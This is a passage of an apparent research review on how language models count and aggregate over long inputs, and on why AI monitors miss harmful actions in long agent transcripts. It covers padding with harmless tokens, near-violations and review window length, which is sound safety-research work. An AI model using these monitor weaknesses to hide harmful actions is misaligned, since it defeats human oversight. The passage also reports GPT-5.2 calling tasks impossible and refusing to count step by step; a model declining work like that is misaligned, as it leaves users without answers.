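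That model often got the last digit of the total right even on rows that were too long for it to count correctly. Asked for the last digit alone, it was correct in 233 of 240 tests on rows of up to 479 items. The last digit determines whether a number is even, so the model might be able to answer the logging question on rows that are too long for it to count. But all these rows had odd lengths, so the test doesn't show that it can tell odd from even. It also wrote a median of 1,800 tokens of reasoning per answer, so the result doesn't show what it can do in a single pass.

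Dai and Fan also asked for the total in English words or as separate digits. These formats didn't consistently raise or lower the limit. Gemini still made errors of exactly 100, so it must lose the hundred before it writes the final answer, possibly during its reasoning.

### Changing the symbol

How far these models can count depends on the symbols used, which would not be the case if they had learned to count in general. Claude Sonnet 5 counted to 89 when commas separated the letters, but only to 19 when section signs (§) did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 without reasoning dropped from 370 to 42 with the same change. The number of tokens per item explains very little of the difference.

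Dai and Fan tested 16 models on 11 versions of the task to see how much the symbols matter. Differences between models accounted for 77% of the variance in the logarithm of capacity, and differences between versions for 6%. The rest came from noise and from particular models doing unusually well or badly on particular versions. Models therefore mostly keep their ranking when the symbols change, but a capacity measured with one set of symbols may not hold for another, even if only the separator in a log changes. Rankings are less stable among models with similar capacities. In six open-weight models whose capacities were within a factor of three, differences between models accounted for only 39% of the variance, and differences between versions for 30%.

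### Seventy-seven models with reasoning on and off

Seventy-seven of the models could be compared with and without reasoning, because their reasoning could be switched off and token counts showed that it was. The median change in capacity from turning reasoning on was zero, although the median model used 224 times as many tokens. For half of the models, the change was between a loss of 3 items and a gain of 7. A few models gained a lot, mostly DeepSeek models that count to only 10 or 15 without reasoning.

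Dai and Fan retested the 16 models whose results with reasoning were limited because they ran out of tokens before answering, this time with four times the token allowance. The median change over all 77 pairs then rose from zero to one item. Ten of the 16 still didn't reach a clear limit, so their true capacities with reasoning may be higher.

Dai and Fan attribute the lack of improvement to missing landmarks. A model can write "40 so far", but it can't use that note to find the 40th item again, because all the items look the same. To continue counting from there, it would already need to know its place in the row.

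The reasoning often had little to do with the answer. Of 697 reasoning texts that ended in a wrong answer or none, 434 didn't contain a calculation that led to the number given. In 125 cases the model wrote its own copy of the row or a numbered list and stopped at a round total, and in 140 it kept rechecking until it ran out of tokens. Some correct answers didn't follow from the reasoning either. For example, one model abandoned its count at 93 and then correctly answered 198. This evidence is limited because a language model helped classify the texts and some developers release only a summary of the reasoning.

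### A count that fades inside the model

To find out where the count gets lost, Dai and Fan examined the internal states of six open-weight models. They fitted a weighted sum of the numbers in the final token's vector to predict the count, much as a simple activation probe does. For rows within a model's capacity, the rounded prediction from early layers matched the true count between 69% and 96% of the time. Predictions from the last layer were right much less often.

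Past the limit, the prediction from the early layer rose with the true count at 30 to 50% of its rate below the limit in five models, and barely rose in the sixth. In the last layer of all six models, the prediction fell as the true count rose. The method could no longer read an exact count from any layer. An activation probe on an early layer might therefore recover a rough total after the model's answer has gone wrong, but not one precise enough to distinguish 400 from 401.

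Reading a number from a model's state doesn't show that the model uses it. When Dai and Fan changed the readable count at the final token, the answer stayed the same. When they shifted the count at every item, from the middle layers onwards, the answer changed in three of the six models. In another experiment, they replaced the internal states of the last 8 to 12 items with those from a row of a different length, then added more items. In 10 of 13 trials, gpt-oss-20b continued exactly from the other row's count. Two other models did so in under half of trials. So in the models that responded, the count builds up across the items, and the later layers have to carry it to the answer.

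### Does a low capacity predict failure on long tasks?

Dai and Fan chose counting because every item changes the total and no single token records it. They hypothesize that long tasks depend on the same ability, which they call task modelling, but stress that they haven't shown counting to be necessary or sufficient for an agent's work.

The main evidence for this is a correlation between counting capacity and the METR time horizon, which measures the length of tasks a model can complete. The correlation was 0.74 across 24 models after controlling for general capability. It was found by searching through 66 benchmarks, though it remained significant after correcting for the size of the search. It is unclear whether counting capacity helps predict the time horizon of models from other developers.

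Some other results don't fit the hypothesis well. Between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8, counting capacity fell from about 620 to at most 133, but the score on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, went up. Agents can also keep notes, so Dai and Fan say it is unclear why an ability that operates without notes should limit them. They raise the possibility that an agent has to take in all its notes in one pass before each step.

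### OOLONG: totals over messages and game transcripts

The other main measurement, *OOLONG* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025), uses text that is closer to a log. It is a two-part benchmark that tests how well models combine many small facts. One part, OOLONG-synth, gives the model a long list of short texts, each with a date and a user number. The texts come from ten existing collections, such as text messages, news headlines and film reviews. The model has to label each text, for example as spam or not, and then answer a question about the list. Some questions are about totals or the most common label, others cover only certain users, and the hardest are about how the labels change over time.

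To make the individual judgements easy, Bertsch and colleagues removed every text that two older models both labelled wrongly, which was never more than 0.64% of a collection. The lists range from about 1,000 to 4 million tokens, and the main test set has 400 questions for each length. At 128,000 tokens, a list of text messages has roughly 2,200 entries, about as many as the overnight log.

OOLONG-real uses transcripts of *Critical Role*, a show in which people play Dungeons & Dragons. Models must answer questions such as how many dice rolls an episode contains or which type of roll is most common. The correct answers come from statistics that fans recorded by hand. Inputs range from one episode (about 55,000 tokens) to 24 episodes (1.3 million tokens). The transcripts are harder to split into separate items, because the players may discuss one spell for many turns or later revise what happened.

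Answers that are labels, dates or users must match exactly. A number earns partial credit according to

$$0.75^{|y - \hat{y}|},$$

where $y$ is the true number and $\hat{y}$ the model's answer. Being off by one earns 0.75 and being off by ten earns 0.06, whether the true total is 20 or 2,000. A score of 60 therefore doesn't mean that the model answered 60% of the questions correctly.

These are some of the scores for models that read the whole text directly, at different lengths in tokens:

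| Model | Synth, 8K | Synth, 32K | Synth, 128K | Real, 55K | Real, 175K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.9 | 81.9 | 62.4 | 64.7 | 54.1 |
| GPT-5 | 85.6 | 76.1 | 46.4 | 58.7 | 36.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.1 | 56.8 | 25.1 | 60.0 | 47.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.4 | 55.7 | 48.0 | 50.6 | 26.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.8 | 47.3 | 23.1 | 45.7 | 25.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 13.9 | 12.9 | 11.9 | 47.9 | 20.8 |

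Long lists were hard for a later model too. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (Sandlund, 2026) generated new OOLONG-synth problems and tested GPT-5.4 on them. The model's score fell from 72 at 10,000 tokens to 48 at 320,000, where guessing would have scored 16. It stayed near 95 at every length on RULER, an older benchmark made up mostly of search tasks.

### Missing answers and missing labels

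Many of the lost points come from questions the model never answered. At 256,000 tokens on OOLONG-synth, Gemini 3 Pro returned nothing for 45% of the questions because it used up its output allowance on reasoning. GPT-5.2 often responded that the task was impossible. It attempted only 32% of the questions at that length and got 52.8% of those right, whereas GPT-5 attempted 83% and got 44.5% of those right. The lower attempt rate explains how the newer model could score lower. In a monitor, software can send an unanswered transcript to a human, but a confident wrong total gives no sign that it needs review.

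The main difficulty with long lists is finding the relevant entries and combining them, not labelling each one correctly. When Bertsch and colleagues put the correct label next to each text, the scores of four models rose by between 0.8 and 10.9 points, but the gain wasn't consistently larger for longer lists, as it would be if labelling errors were adding up. GPT-5 gained at least as much as the much weaker GPT-5-nano, so better labelling doesn't explain the difference between them either. Limited bandwidth and diluted attention would both produce this pattern, and the experiment doesn't separate them.

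In the formal versions of the six log questions, the labels are also given. This experiment suggests that much of the difficulty remains even then. But OOLONG's labels are easy by design, and judging whether an agent's command was authorized is much harder. Labelling could therefore cause a larger share of a real monitor's errors.

### How one benchmark produces scores from 0 to 87

Published OOLONG scores are hard to compare, even for the same model. Bertsch and colleagues report that GPT-5 averages 70.8 on OOLONG-synth at lengths of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) quotes a score of 59.2 for GPT-5 on 199 questions from the two collections set aside for validation, with lists of up to 4 million tokens. GPT-5 accepts only 400,000 tokens, so the longest lists don't fit.

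Scoring rules also differ. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) asks only for the most or least frequent label and accepts any answer whose first line contains that label. With two possible labels, a random guess would be right half the time.

The most extreme results come from *Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026), which replicates earlier work on recursive language models. Kimi K2 scored 86.6% and DeepSeek V3.2 scored 0.0% when reading the text directly. According to Wang, DeepSeek had found the answers but scored zero because it wrote long explanations where the scoring program expected a line such as "Answer: 5".

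Kimi's score comes from a single run on 20 questions, all about one collection with six labels. Wang allowed lists of between 1,024 and 65,536 tokens and took the first 20 questions that qualified. OOLONG asks 25 questions about each list, so all 20 may have concerned the same list, possibly a very short one. One answer that Wang reproduces gives counts of four texts for one label and three for another, which would fit a list of about 25 texts, or roughly 1,000 tokens. If so, Kimi's 86.6% is unremarkable, since several models in the table score about as high at 8,000 tokens.

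Wang's stated scoring formula would have made the test harder, because an answer off by one would score only 0.25 and an answer off by two would score nothing. But Wang also says the scoring matches OOLONG's official code, so the formula may be a mistake.

### When entries have landmarks

The two measurements differ in whether a model can find its place again. In OOLONG-synth, it can write "spam, user 417, 3 May" and later use that note to find the message. A row of identical letters has no such details to note. Log entries usually differ in time, content or number, so in this respect a log is more like OOLONG. The closest match to the counting task would be a log without timestamps in which an agent stuck in a loop repeats one command.

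Landmarks help a great deal when the model can write down intermediate results. Dai and Fan gave Claude Sonnet 5, which has a capacity of 89, chains in which each word points to the next. It usually reached the correct end of chains up to 299 links long. GPT-5.6 Terra, which has a capacity of 115, tracked a four-state machine through 320 steps with 97% accuracy. The logging question is a simpler task of the same kind, with two states.

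Without written reasoning, counting can be harder when the items are mixed with other symbols. Dai and Fan tested the six open-weight models on such mixtures and had them answer immediately. Accuracy was between 10% and 48%, even at counts well below those the same models managed with identical items. A fast monitor that can count 50 identical letters may therefore be unable to find 20 deletions among 1,980 other actions.

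Performance also depends on whether each step shows where to look next. In *LongHarness Bench* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests on long inputs, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly traced an eight-step calculation through 320 shuffled records in 94% of cases, despite a counting capacity of only 96. Each result led it to the next record. But when it had to find the 15 memos out of 700 that contradicted facts stated elsewhere, it named exactly the right set in only 44% of cases, with a single missed memo counting as failure. The first task resembles tracing a payroll file through a few copies, while the second is more like checking a whole log for inconsistencies.

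Agents that collect the records themselves also do worse as the amount of text grows. *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) gave agents office tasks, such as compiling an exam timetable from course pages and emails, and added more records while keeping the instructions the same. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 96.0% of the tasks with 8,000 tokens of records and 14.7% with 256,000. The largest collections exceeded its limit of 200,000 tokens, so it lost some of the earlier text, but its success rate had already fallen to 65.3% with 64,000 tokens.

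## Does written reasoning remove the limits?

The proofs that place transformers inside TC0 cover a single forward pass. Written reasoning uses many passes in sequence, so the number of layers no longer limits the number of sequential steps.

### What intermediate tokens add

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, compare the transformer with a Turing machine, the standard formal model of a computer. Let $\mathsf{CoT}(t(n))$ be the set of problems that some transformer can decide by writing $t(n)$ tokens on an input of length $n$, and $\mathsf{TIME}(t(n))$ the set that a Turing machine can decide in about $t(n)$ steps. They prove that

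$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \widetilde{\mathsf{TIME}}(t(n)^2 + n^2),$$

where the tilde means that the bound ignores powers of $\log n$. If the model may write any polynomial number of tokens, both ends become PTIME, so transformers of this kind decide exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time.

| Tokens written | What a transformer can decide |
|---|---|
| About $\log n$ | Only problems in TC0 |
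| About $n$ | Every regular language, among others |
| About $n^2$ | Directed reachability, among others |
| Any polynomial in $n$ | Exactly the problems in PTIME |

The first row comes from the survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta. For a log of 2,000 actions, $\log_2 n$ is about 11, and Merrill and Sabharwal couldn't name a concrete problem where so little writing would help.

In the proof, the transformer imitates a Turing machine, which reads and writes symbols on a tape, one cell at a time. Each token the model writes records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved in one step. To work out the next step, the model needs the symbol in the current cell. It adds up all the moves so far to get the cell's number, then looks for the latest token it wrote when the machine was at that cell.

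Attention returns averages, so at position $i$ the model has $x/i$ instead of the cell number $x$, and the same cell gives different values at different positions. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this by forming the vector $(x/i,\ 1/i,\ -x/i,\ -1/i)$ and using layer normalization to rescale it to length one, which cancels the factor $1/i$. Two rescaled vectors are equal exactly when their cell numbers are equal.

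The construction assumes averaging hard attention, precision that grows like $\log n$ and a slightly modified normalization. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that growing precision isn't essential. With a fixed number of bits per number and vectors whose length grows like $\log n$, a transformer that writes $T$ tokens can solve any problem that a circuit with $T$ gates can. In a single pass, a transformer with fixed precision cannot even compute majority. Both results show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them.

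### A running total for the log

Suppose the monitor has to decide whether flagged actions outnumber cleared ones among 2,000 actions. It writes one line per action, with the action's number and the current lead of flagged over cleared. If the line for action 1,311 is "1,311: +4" and action 1,312 is flagged, the next line is "1,312: +5". Each line depends only on the previous line and the current action's mark. If the lead is positive after 2,000 lines, flagged actions outnumber cleared ones.

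Written reasoning turns one hard step into 2,000 easy ones. In a single pass, a BAPO needs a summary that grows with the length of the log. *Reasoning About Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) gives a written counting procedure in which the BAPO needs no summary and attends to two tokens per step, however long the log is.

The same method works for the logging question, with "on" or "off" on each line, and for the deletions question. For the credential question, the monitor could instead go through the 300 names and check whether the agent ever revoked each one.

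### How long the reasoning must be

Tomlinson and colleagues also prove that most of this written reasoning is unavoidable. A BAPO with fixed bandwidth needs a number of reasoning tokens at least proportional to the input length to solve majority, triplet matching (checking whether some pair of items together cancels the last one) and reachability.

This is because the summary that crosses a cut depends only on the text before the cut. Writing more tokens after the cut doesn't change the summary, so each extra step can add only a few more attended tokens. As in the single-pass proofs, two inputs with different answers share a block of identical entries that attracts the attention. If the reasoning has too few steps for attention to reach beyond this block, the BAPO receives the same information at every step for both inputs, so it writes the same reasoning and gives the same answer.

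Some hard problems need less written reasoning than others. If every item points to exactly one other, following $k$ pointers takes about $k$ tokens, even in a very long text. Tracing an upload back to the payroll file through three copies could therefore take only a few tokens, if each file came from a single source.

The minimum length of the reasoning also depends on the theoretical model. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) proves that, in hard-attention transformers, the reasoning needed for parity must grow linearly with input length too. But parity is easy for a BAPO, and a transformer with four layers of softmax attention can compute it with no written reasoning.

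A vote among many monitors that reason briefly is no substitute for one long chain of reasoning. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) studies the problem of deciding which of two points is connected to a given starting point. One chain of polynomial length solves it. A majority vote over polynomially many chains of fixed length does barely better than chance, assuming that TC0 doesn't contain all problems solvable with logarithmic memory. The paper also analyses a simplified model in which each step looks up the neighbours of one point. If the points form two separate paths of 40 links, a model that makes 19 lookups is right exactly half the time, and voting doesn't help because each vote is a guess.

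Tomlinson and colleagues compared the BAPO bounds with real models by testing GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both since replaced by newer models, on the three hard problems with 5 to 101 items. Without reasoning, GPT-5.2's accuracy soon fell to chance as the inputs grew. With any level of reasoning, it was nearly perfect, and its token use grew roughly in proportion to input length. Gemini used 8,000 to 9,000 tokens on majority and triplet matching at 101 items, but its accuracy on majority still dropped to about 75%.

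That is 80 to 90 tokens per item. At the same rate, a log of 2,000 actions would take about 170,000 tokens, more than five times Gemini 2.5 Pro's largest reasoning budget. Much of this reasoning seems avoidable. When GPT-5.2 had to reason in its visible answer and use exactly 200 words, it was nearly perfect at triplet matching and reachability with 101 items, though limits of 50 and 100 words lowered its accuracy. On the majority task, it often refused to count step by step or gave a wrong total without showing a count.

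Even one token per action becomes expensive if the monitor works live. An offline monitor writes 2,000 tokens once. A monitor that checks the log after every action, and starts its count afresh each time, writes

$$1 + 2 + \dots + 2{,}000 = 2{,}001{,}000$$

tokens. At 85 tokens per action, the total would be about 170 million. The monitor could avoid this by keeping its earlier count and adding one line per action, but then it would also keep any mistake in that count.

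### Counting records scattered through essays

*Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (Shan, Hu and colleagues, September 2026) is the most systematic test of how much reasoning helps models count in long texts. The researchers hid up to 20 short records, each giving a city and its audit score, in passages from Paul Graham's essays, and asked the models to count the records. They compared answers with and without reasoning in 12 groups of open-weight models, on passages of 1,000 to 20,000 tokens.

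Without reasoning, the models could count only a few records. In the shortest passages, median accuracy across the groups was 100% for three records, 30% for ten and 0% for twenty. Reasoning raised every group's accuracy, averaged over all counts and lengths. The smallest gain was from 50% to 78%, for a pair of Ministral models, and the largest was from 36% to 99%, for Qwen3-14B.

Part of this gain disappeared on longer passages. Shan and colleagues tested two of the models, Qwen3-32B and Gemma-4-31B, on passages of up to 100,000 tokens. With reasoning, the models averaged 98% and 99% accuracy, respectively, on passages of up to 20,000 tokens. Their averages over the full range imply about 50% and 78% on the longer passages. The limit of 4,096 output tokens explains some of this decline. With a single record in 100,000 tokens, Qwen3-32B was right in 14 of 30 trials with reasoning and 22 of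 30 without it. In 12 of the 16 failures with reasoning, it ran out of output tokens, mostly while repeating phrases.

Reasoning had no effect on the median model in the 77 pairs that Dai and Fan tested on rows of identical items. The two results are consistent because the records, unlike the identical items, have names. A model can write "Seoul" and then look for the next record after Seoul's. Shan and colleagues found attention heads in Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B that did this by concentrating on one record at a time as the list grew. Without reasoning, the models spread their attention over all the records.

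The final count then came from the written list. Shan and colleagues blanked out Qwen3-8B's internal representations of the original records after it had finished its reasoning, and its accuracy stayed at 97%. When they blanked out the list instead, accuracy fell to 1%.

Even listing the letters in a row is difficult for a model when the letters are identical. Dai and Fan asked two models to copy such a row, and both began to make mistakes after a few hundred items. A model that can't reliably copy the row won't get a reliable total by numbering the copy.

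Deletions in a log are more like the cities than the letters. But the essays contained nothing else that looked like an audit record, whereas a log has thousands of similar commands, and the monitor has to decide which of them count.

### One per cent per step

Shan and colleagues explain the remaining errors with a simple approximation. If the model fails at each of $N$ steps with probability $g$, independently of the others, its final count is right with probability

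$$(1-g)^N.$$

With a 1% error rate per step, the chance of making no mistake is 82% over 20 steps but 13% over 200. For a 90% chance of checking all 2,000 actions without a mistake, a monitor could make only about one error in 19,000 steps. The monitor would do much better if it could jump from deletion to deletion, because 20 deletions would then take 20 steps.

Shan and colleagues fitted a slightly extended version of the approximation to each group, with a separate $g$ for each passage length. It described the median accuracies with reasoning well, but they inferred $g$ from final answers and never measured errors at single steps. The approximation also predicts accuracy on longer passages poorly. When they let $g$ grow in proportion to length and fitted the approximation on passages of up to 20,000 tokens, its typical error on longer passages was 44 percentage points for Qwen3-32B.

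Some models make very few errors per step. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then a list of words whose numbers they had to add up. GPT-5 was right at least 80% of the time on lists of up to 2,176 words, Claude Sonnet 4 on lists of up to 432, and Gemini 2.5 Pro on lists of up to 120. If errors were independent, that would be about one error in 9,800 steps for GPT-5 and one in 540 for Gemini. Without reasoning, even large models such as DeepSeek-V3 couldn't handle more than six words.

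So a model from 2025 could usually keep a running total over as many entries as the overnight log has. Yet GPT-5 did poorly on OOLONG lists with about as many entries, where each entry is a whole message that the model has to label itself. The error rate per step evidently depends a great deal on how hard each entry is to find and classify.

A model's error rate can also change during a task. Sinha and colleagues had models add one number per turn without reasoning, and replaced some of their earlier answers with wrong ones. The models made more new mistakes when the history contained more wrong answers. Larger models had the same problem, but Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on did not, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

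A wrong total can persist even if every later step is correct. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had Qwen3-8B process 400 records one at a time without reasoning and number each answer. The model made no numbering errors in 20 runs. But when Serval raised one of the written numbers by 10, the model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs. Repeating the correct number before each record corrected the numbering within two steps.

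Irrelevant text alone caused such errors. When Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before each record, the numbering went wrong in every run, though the model processed the records about as well as before. Real logs contain many long tool outputs that are irrelevant to the count. A live monitor that carries its total forward could lose count in the same way, and a single error would reverse its answer to the logging question from then on.

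Errors sometimes build up more slowly than people expect. Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, had gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a kind of digital fingerprint, through 196 tool calls, carrying four large numbers from call to call. If errors compound at a constant rate, an accuracy of 99% per step would give a success rate of 14%. Of the 34 runs on the main provider that produced a result, 21 (62%) were correct. This is still consistent with a constant error rate, because an accuracy of 99.75% per step would give about the same success rate. The 34 runs also exclude 71 others that never produced a result, some of which were aborted development runs.

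The failures are better evidence against treating errors as independent. Seven of the long runs skipped exactly rounds 40 to 47 of the algorithm's 64 rounds, and none of the successful runs did. The success rate also fell sharply when the software removed the model's earlier reasoning from its input between calls. A monitor's reliability may therefore depend on whether the software running it keeps its earlier reasoning in its input.

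### Does the procedure carry over to longer logs?

A model that learned to reason through logs of 200 actions might fail on logs of 2,000. To find out which reasoning procedures should generalize to longer inputs, Kraus and colleagues extended C-RASP to models that write intermediate tokens. They prove that if a C-RASP program can generate the reasoning with a fixed set of symbols, the problem it solves is in TC0. So under the idealized training that C-RASP assumes, a model using a fixed set of symbols can't solve problems outside TC0 with reasoning that stays correct at every greater length, although it can if the reasoning doesn't have to generalize this way.

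For the overnight log, the barrier doesn't affect the questions about logging, deletions and majority, which are all in TC0. It does affect the general copying question and tracking five files that the agent keeps swapping, which are both outside TC0 under standard conjectures.

Reasoning helps with the logging question. No C-RASP program can compute parity in one pass, but a program that writes intermediate tokens can. It alternates between "even" and "odd", starting with "even", and stops when it has written one more word than there are switch commands. With three commands it writes four words, and the last one, "odd", is the answer. At each step it only has to compare two counts.

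Many other procedures need operations that C-RASP lacks. The Turing machine construction repeatedly looks up the latest token written at a given cell. Finding the latest of several matching items is a known obstacle to length generalization, and so is copying arbitrary text. Kraus and colleagues get around both obstacles by changing what the model writes. They give every cell a unique label, and the model records the old and new values with each change. They prove that if the supply of labels grows with the input, a transformer can learn to simulate any Turing machine in a way that generalizes to longer inputs.

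In experiments, small transformers trained with ordinary written reasoning did not generalize to longer inputs when computing parity, evaluating logical formulas or tracking swapped objects. Unique labels and records of changes improved the results.

Suppose an agent repeatedly overwrites a temporary file, alternating between payroll data and harmless data. A monitor that records only the new contents each time must find its latest note to determine what the file currently holds. If it instead records each change as "harmless to payroll" or "payroll to harmless", it can compare how often each has occurred. The file holds payroll data when the first change has occurred once more than the second.

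## What do monitors miss on long transcripts?

Counting letters and adding numbers are only stand-ins for a monitor's work. In *Classifier Context Rot* (May 2026), Martin and Roger tested three models on the actual task of deciding whether a coding agent has done something harmful. Transcripts of coding agents often exceed 500,000 tokens, but earlier tests of monitors rarely included any longer than 100,000.

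### 800,000 harmless tokens

The models were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with different amounts of reasoning. The instructions resembled those Anthropic uses for offline monitoring. The reply had to begin with the verdict, so a model with reasoning off had to reach it in a single pass. Martin and Roger adjusted the wording of the instructions for each model until the model flagged fewer than 2% of harmless transcripts. They didn't measure the false-alarm rate more precisely than that, so their results are better for comparing one model's performance on transcripts of different lengths than for comparing models with each other.

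Martin and Roger took transcripts that each contained one short harmful episode and added 800,000 tokens of harmless activity from real coding sessions. Models then missed the episode 2 to 30 times as often as in the original transcripts. A model whose miss rate rose thirtyfold must have originally missed at most 3.3% of the episodes, so a nearly perfect score on short transcripts is weak evidence of performance on long ones. *The Oversight Gap* reports a similar drop in sessions of up to 64 turns, where two of seven monitors went from nearly perfect on short sessions to barely better than chance on long ones.

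In a second test, the harmful actions were obvious. All three models detected them much less often in long transcripts than in short ones, and none caught all of them. This task is a version of the password question, which none of the three theories classifies as hard. The harmful actions were in the text, and the same models could recognize such actions in shorter transcripts, so the misses must have another cause. Diluted attention is plausible, but the experiment didn't measure attention.

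More reasoning usually helped. In one condition with about 600,000 tokens of added text, detection fell to 5% without reasoning but dropped much less for Opus 4.6 with reasoning. However, a larger reasoning budget didn't help GPT-5.4 in the test with added text and subtler harm, and Opus 4.6 didn't use the larger budget it was given. Reminders within the transcript and repeated checks also helped in some conditions.

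Fine-tuning mainly helped with obvious harmful actions. Martin and Roger trained GPT-4.1 on two kinds of 65,000-token inputs. The first were real transcripts with a one-line harmful action inserted. Training on these greatly improved results on the very similar test with obvious actions, but brought no statistically significant gain on the subtler one. The second were artificial records, such as a company's spending log with a policy on which employees needed approval for which purchases. Training on these brought small gains on the obvious actions and made the model worse at the subtler ones, and using more varied logs didn't help.

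They concluded that neither kind of data was good enough for training a monitor. But the large gain on the similar test suggests that current models could monitor better with the right training.

### Is length itself the problem?

Adding real coding sessions to a transcript makes it longer, but also adds thousands of commands that resemble the harmful one. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) separates these two effects in a simple lookup task, with inputs of 512 to 32,000 tokens. At equal length, performance depended on what filled the input and how much attention the relevant statement still received. A single statement that gave a different value for the same key made the loss in performance 9 to 110 times as large.

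If the same holds for monitors, 800,000 tokens of unrelated prose would impair them less than a shorter log full of near-violations. Martin and Roger's transcripts are more realistic than either, but that realism makes it impossible to separate the effect of length from the effect of competing near-violations.

Some other evidence that performance declines with length is weaker than it looks. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) tests whether models can name the step that caused an agent's task to fail. Existing methods got between 35% and 50% right on short transcripts and less than 15% on long ones. But models had to name the exact step, which is harder to do by luck when there are more steps. A random guess is right 11% of the time with nine steps and less than 1% with 120. The methods that simply prompted a model also cut off part of the longest transcripts, which may have removed evidence they needed.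 The task also differs from detecting harm, since the failure is already known.

### Alarms that come in time

A live monitor has to catch harm early enough to stop it. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) measures this with records of coding agents in which one step marks the start of the harmful behaviour. Among the harmful runs that a monitor flags, it counts the share in which the first alarm comes at that step or within the next three. An alarm before that step earns no credit. For a monitor based on GPT-4.1-mini, this share fell from 71% in runs of 3 to 8 steps to 59% in runs of 9 to 14 and 47% in runs of 15 to 20.

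The measure itself accounts for part of this fall, because four steps cover most of what remains of an eight-step run but much less of a twenty-step run. A longer run also has more harmless steps that can set off an alarm too early. Felicia and colleagues also tested a filter of 847 fixed text patterns, whose timing was no better than chance in their main test. Its share fell too, from 34% in the shortest runs to 18% in the longest.

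They then varied how much of the record the GPT-4.1-mini monitor received:

| Text given to the monitor | Timely alarms among flagged runs | Harmful runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Current step only | 52% | 58% |
| Three earlier steps as well | 56% | 60% |
| Five earlier steps as well | 59% | 62% |
| All earlier steps | 55% | 60% |

Felicia and colleagues conclude that irrelevant early steps dilute the signal. However, the difference between five steps and the full history is small, at two percentage points in the last column, or about 13 of 639 harmful runs. The full history was also never longer than 19 steps.

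A short window also leaves out information the monitor needs to judge some actions correctly. In the payroll example, a monitor that receives only the upload and the five actions before it cannot connect the archive with the payroll file. Five steps may be the best setting on StepShield because most of its harmful steps can be recognized from nearby text.

### More actions, more rejections

Some monitors approve planned actions before they run, and can review either one action or several at a time. Han, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative*, tested how the number of actions affects the verdict. They built pairs of plans that were identical except for the last action, which was correct in one plan and wrong in the other. Six models then reviewed the last one, two, three, five or eight actions of each plan. The score was

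$$J = \text{share of wrong plans rejected} - \text{share of correct plans rejected},$$

which is 1 for a perfect monitor and 0 for one that rejects everything. These are the results of two of the models on a simulated shop's customer service:

| Actions reviewed | Llama 3.3 70B: wrong / correct plans rejected | J | Claude Opus 4.8: wrong / correct plans rejected | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.5% / 41.9% | 0.35 | 98.5% / 3.2% | 0.95 |
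| 2 | 79.5% / 19.4% | 0.60 | 100% / 19.4% | 0.81 |
| 5 | 91.5% / 80.6% | 0.11 | 100% / 74.2% | 0.26 |
| 8 | 97.0% / 93.5% | 0.04 | 100% / 100% | 0.00 |

All six models did best with one or two actions, both here and in a second setting where agents worked across several apps. Longer reviews seem to work better only if you look at the wrong plans alone. The false-rejection rates are rough because the shop had only 31 correct plans, but their rise is far too large to be chance.

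Monitors reject more correct plans when they review more actions at once, but length in tokens isn't the cause. A monitor reviewing eight planned actions at once can't see their results, because none of the actions has run yet. Han and colleagues repeated the test with Llama and supplied the results of the earlier actions. At eight actions, the share of correct plans Llama rejected fell from 93.5% to 29.0%, and J rose from 0.04 to 0.49. Adding meaningless filler of similar length made no such difference. In the second setting, supplying results removed only 38% of the rise in false rejections, and Han and colleagues couldn't explain the rest.

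The shop experiment therefore mostly concerns missing evidence, and it reveals little about offline monitors that receive completed transcripts with all the results. It does include one failure of length generalization. After Han and colleagues fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on reviews of one and two actions, the model still rejected 93.5% of the correct plans when it reviewed eight actions.

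When one flagged step is enough to flag the whole record, checking one step at a time raises the risk of a false alarm with every step. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that, under this rule, DeepSeek V4 Flash cleared only 17.8% of the records that had nothing wrong with them, while Claude Fable 5 cleared 96.7%.

### The right share of the wrong sentences

Models moderating ordinary text show a similar decline at much shorter lengths. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) asked three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to identify the toxic, offensive or hateful sentences in numbered lists of social media posts and comments. One experiment kept the number of harmful sentences fixed while the list grew to as many as 200 sentences. In longer lists, the models found fewer of the harmful sentences, and more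 of the sentences they flagged were harmless.

Even so, the share of sentences the models flagged was close to the true share of harmful ones, and closer than when they judged sentences one by one. In a collection where 38% of the sentences were hate speech, Llama 3 8B flagged 71% of all the sentences when it judged each separately. Ghorbanpour and Fraser suggest that a list helps the model estimate how many sentences are harmful, but not enough to identify which ones.

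An attention average can also preserve a proportion while losing track of individual items. But the experiment doesn't show that the models computed a proportion internally. They only listed sentences, and a list that misses ten harmful sentences but wrongly includes ten harmless ones still has the right length. The models were also small, and they did worst when harmful sentences were rare, as harmful actions are in most real logs.

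### What an activation probe can add up

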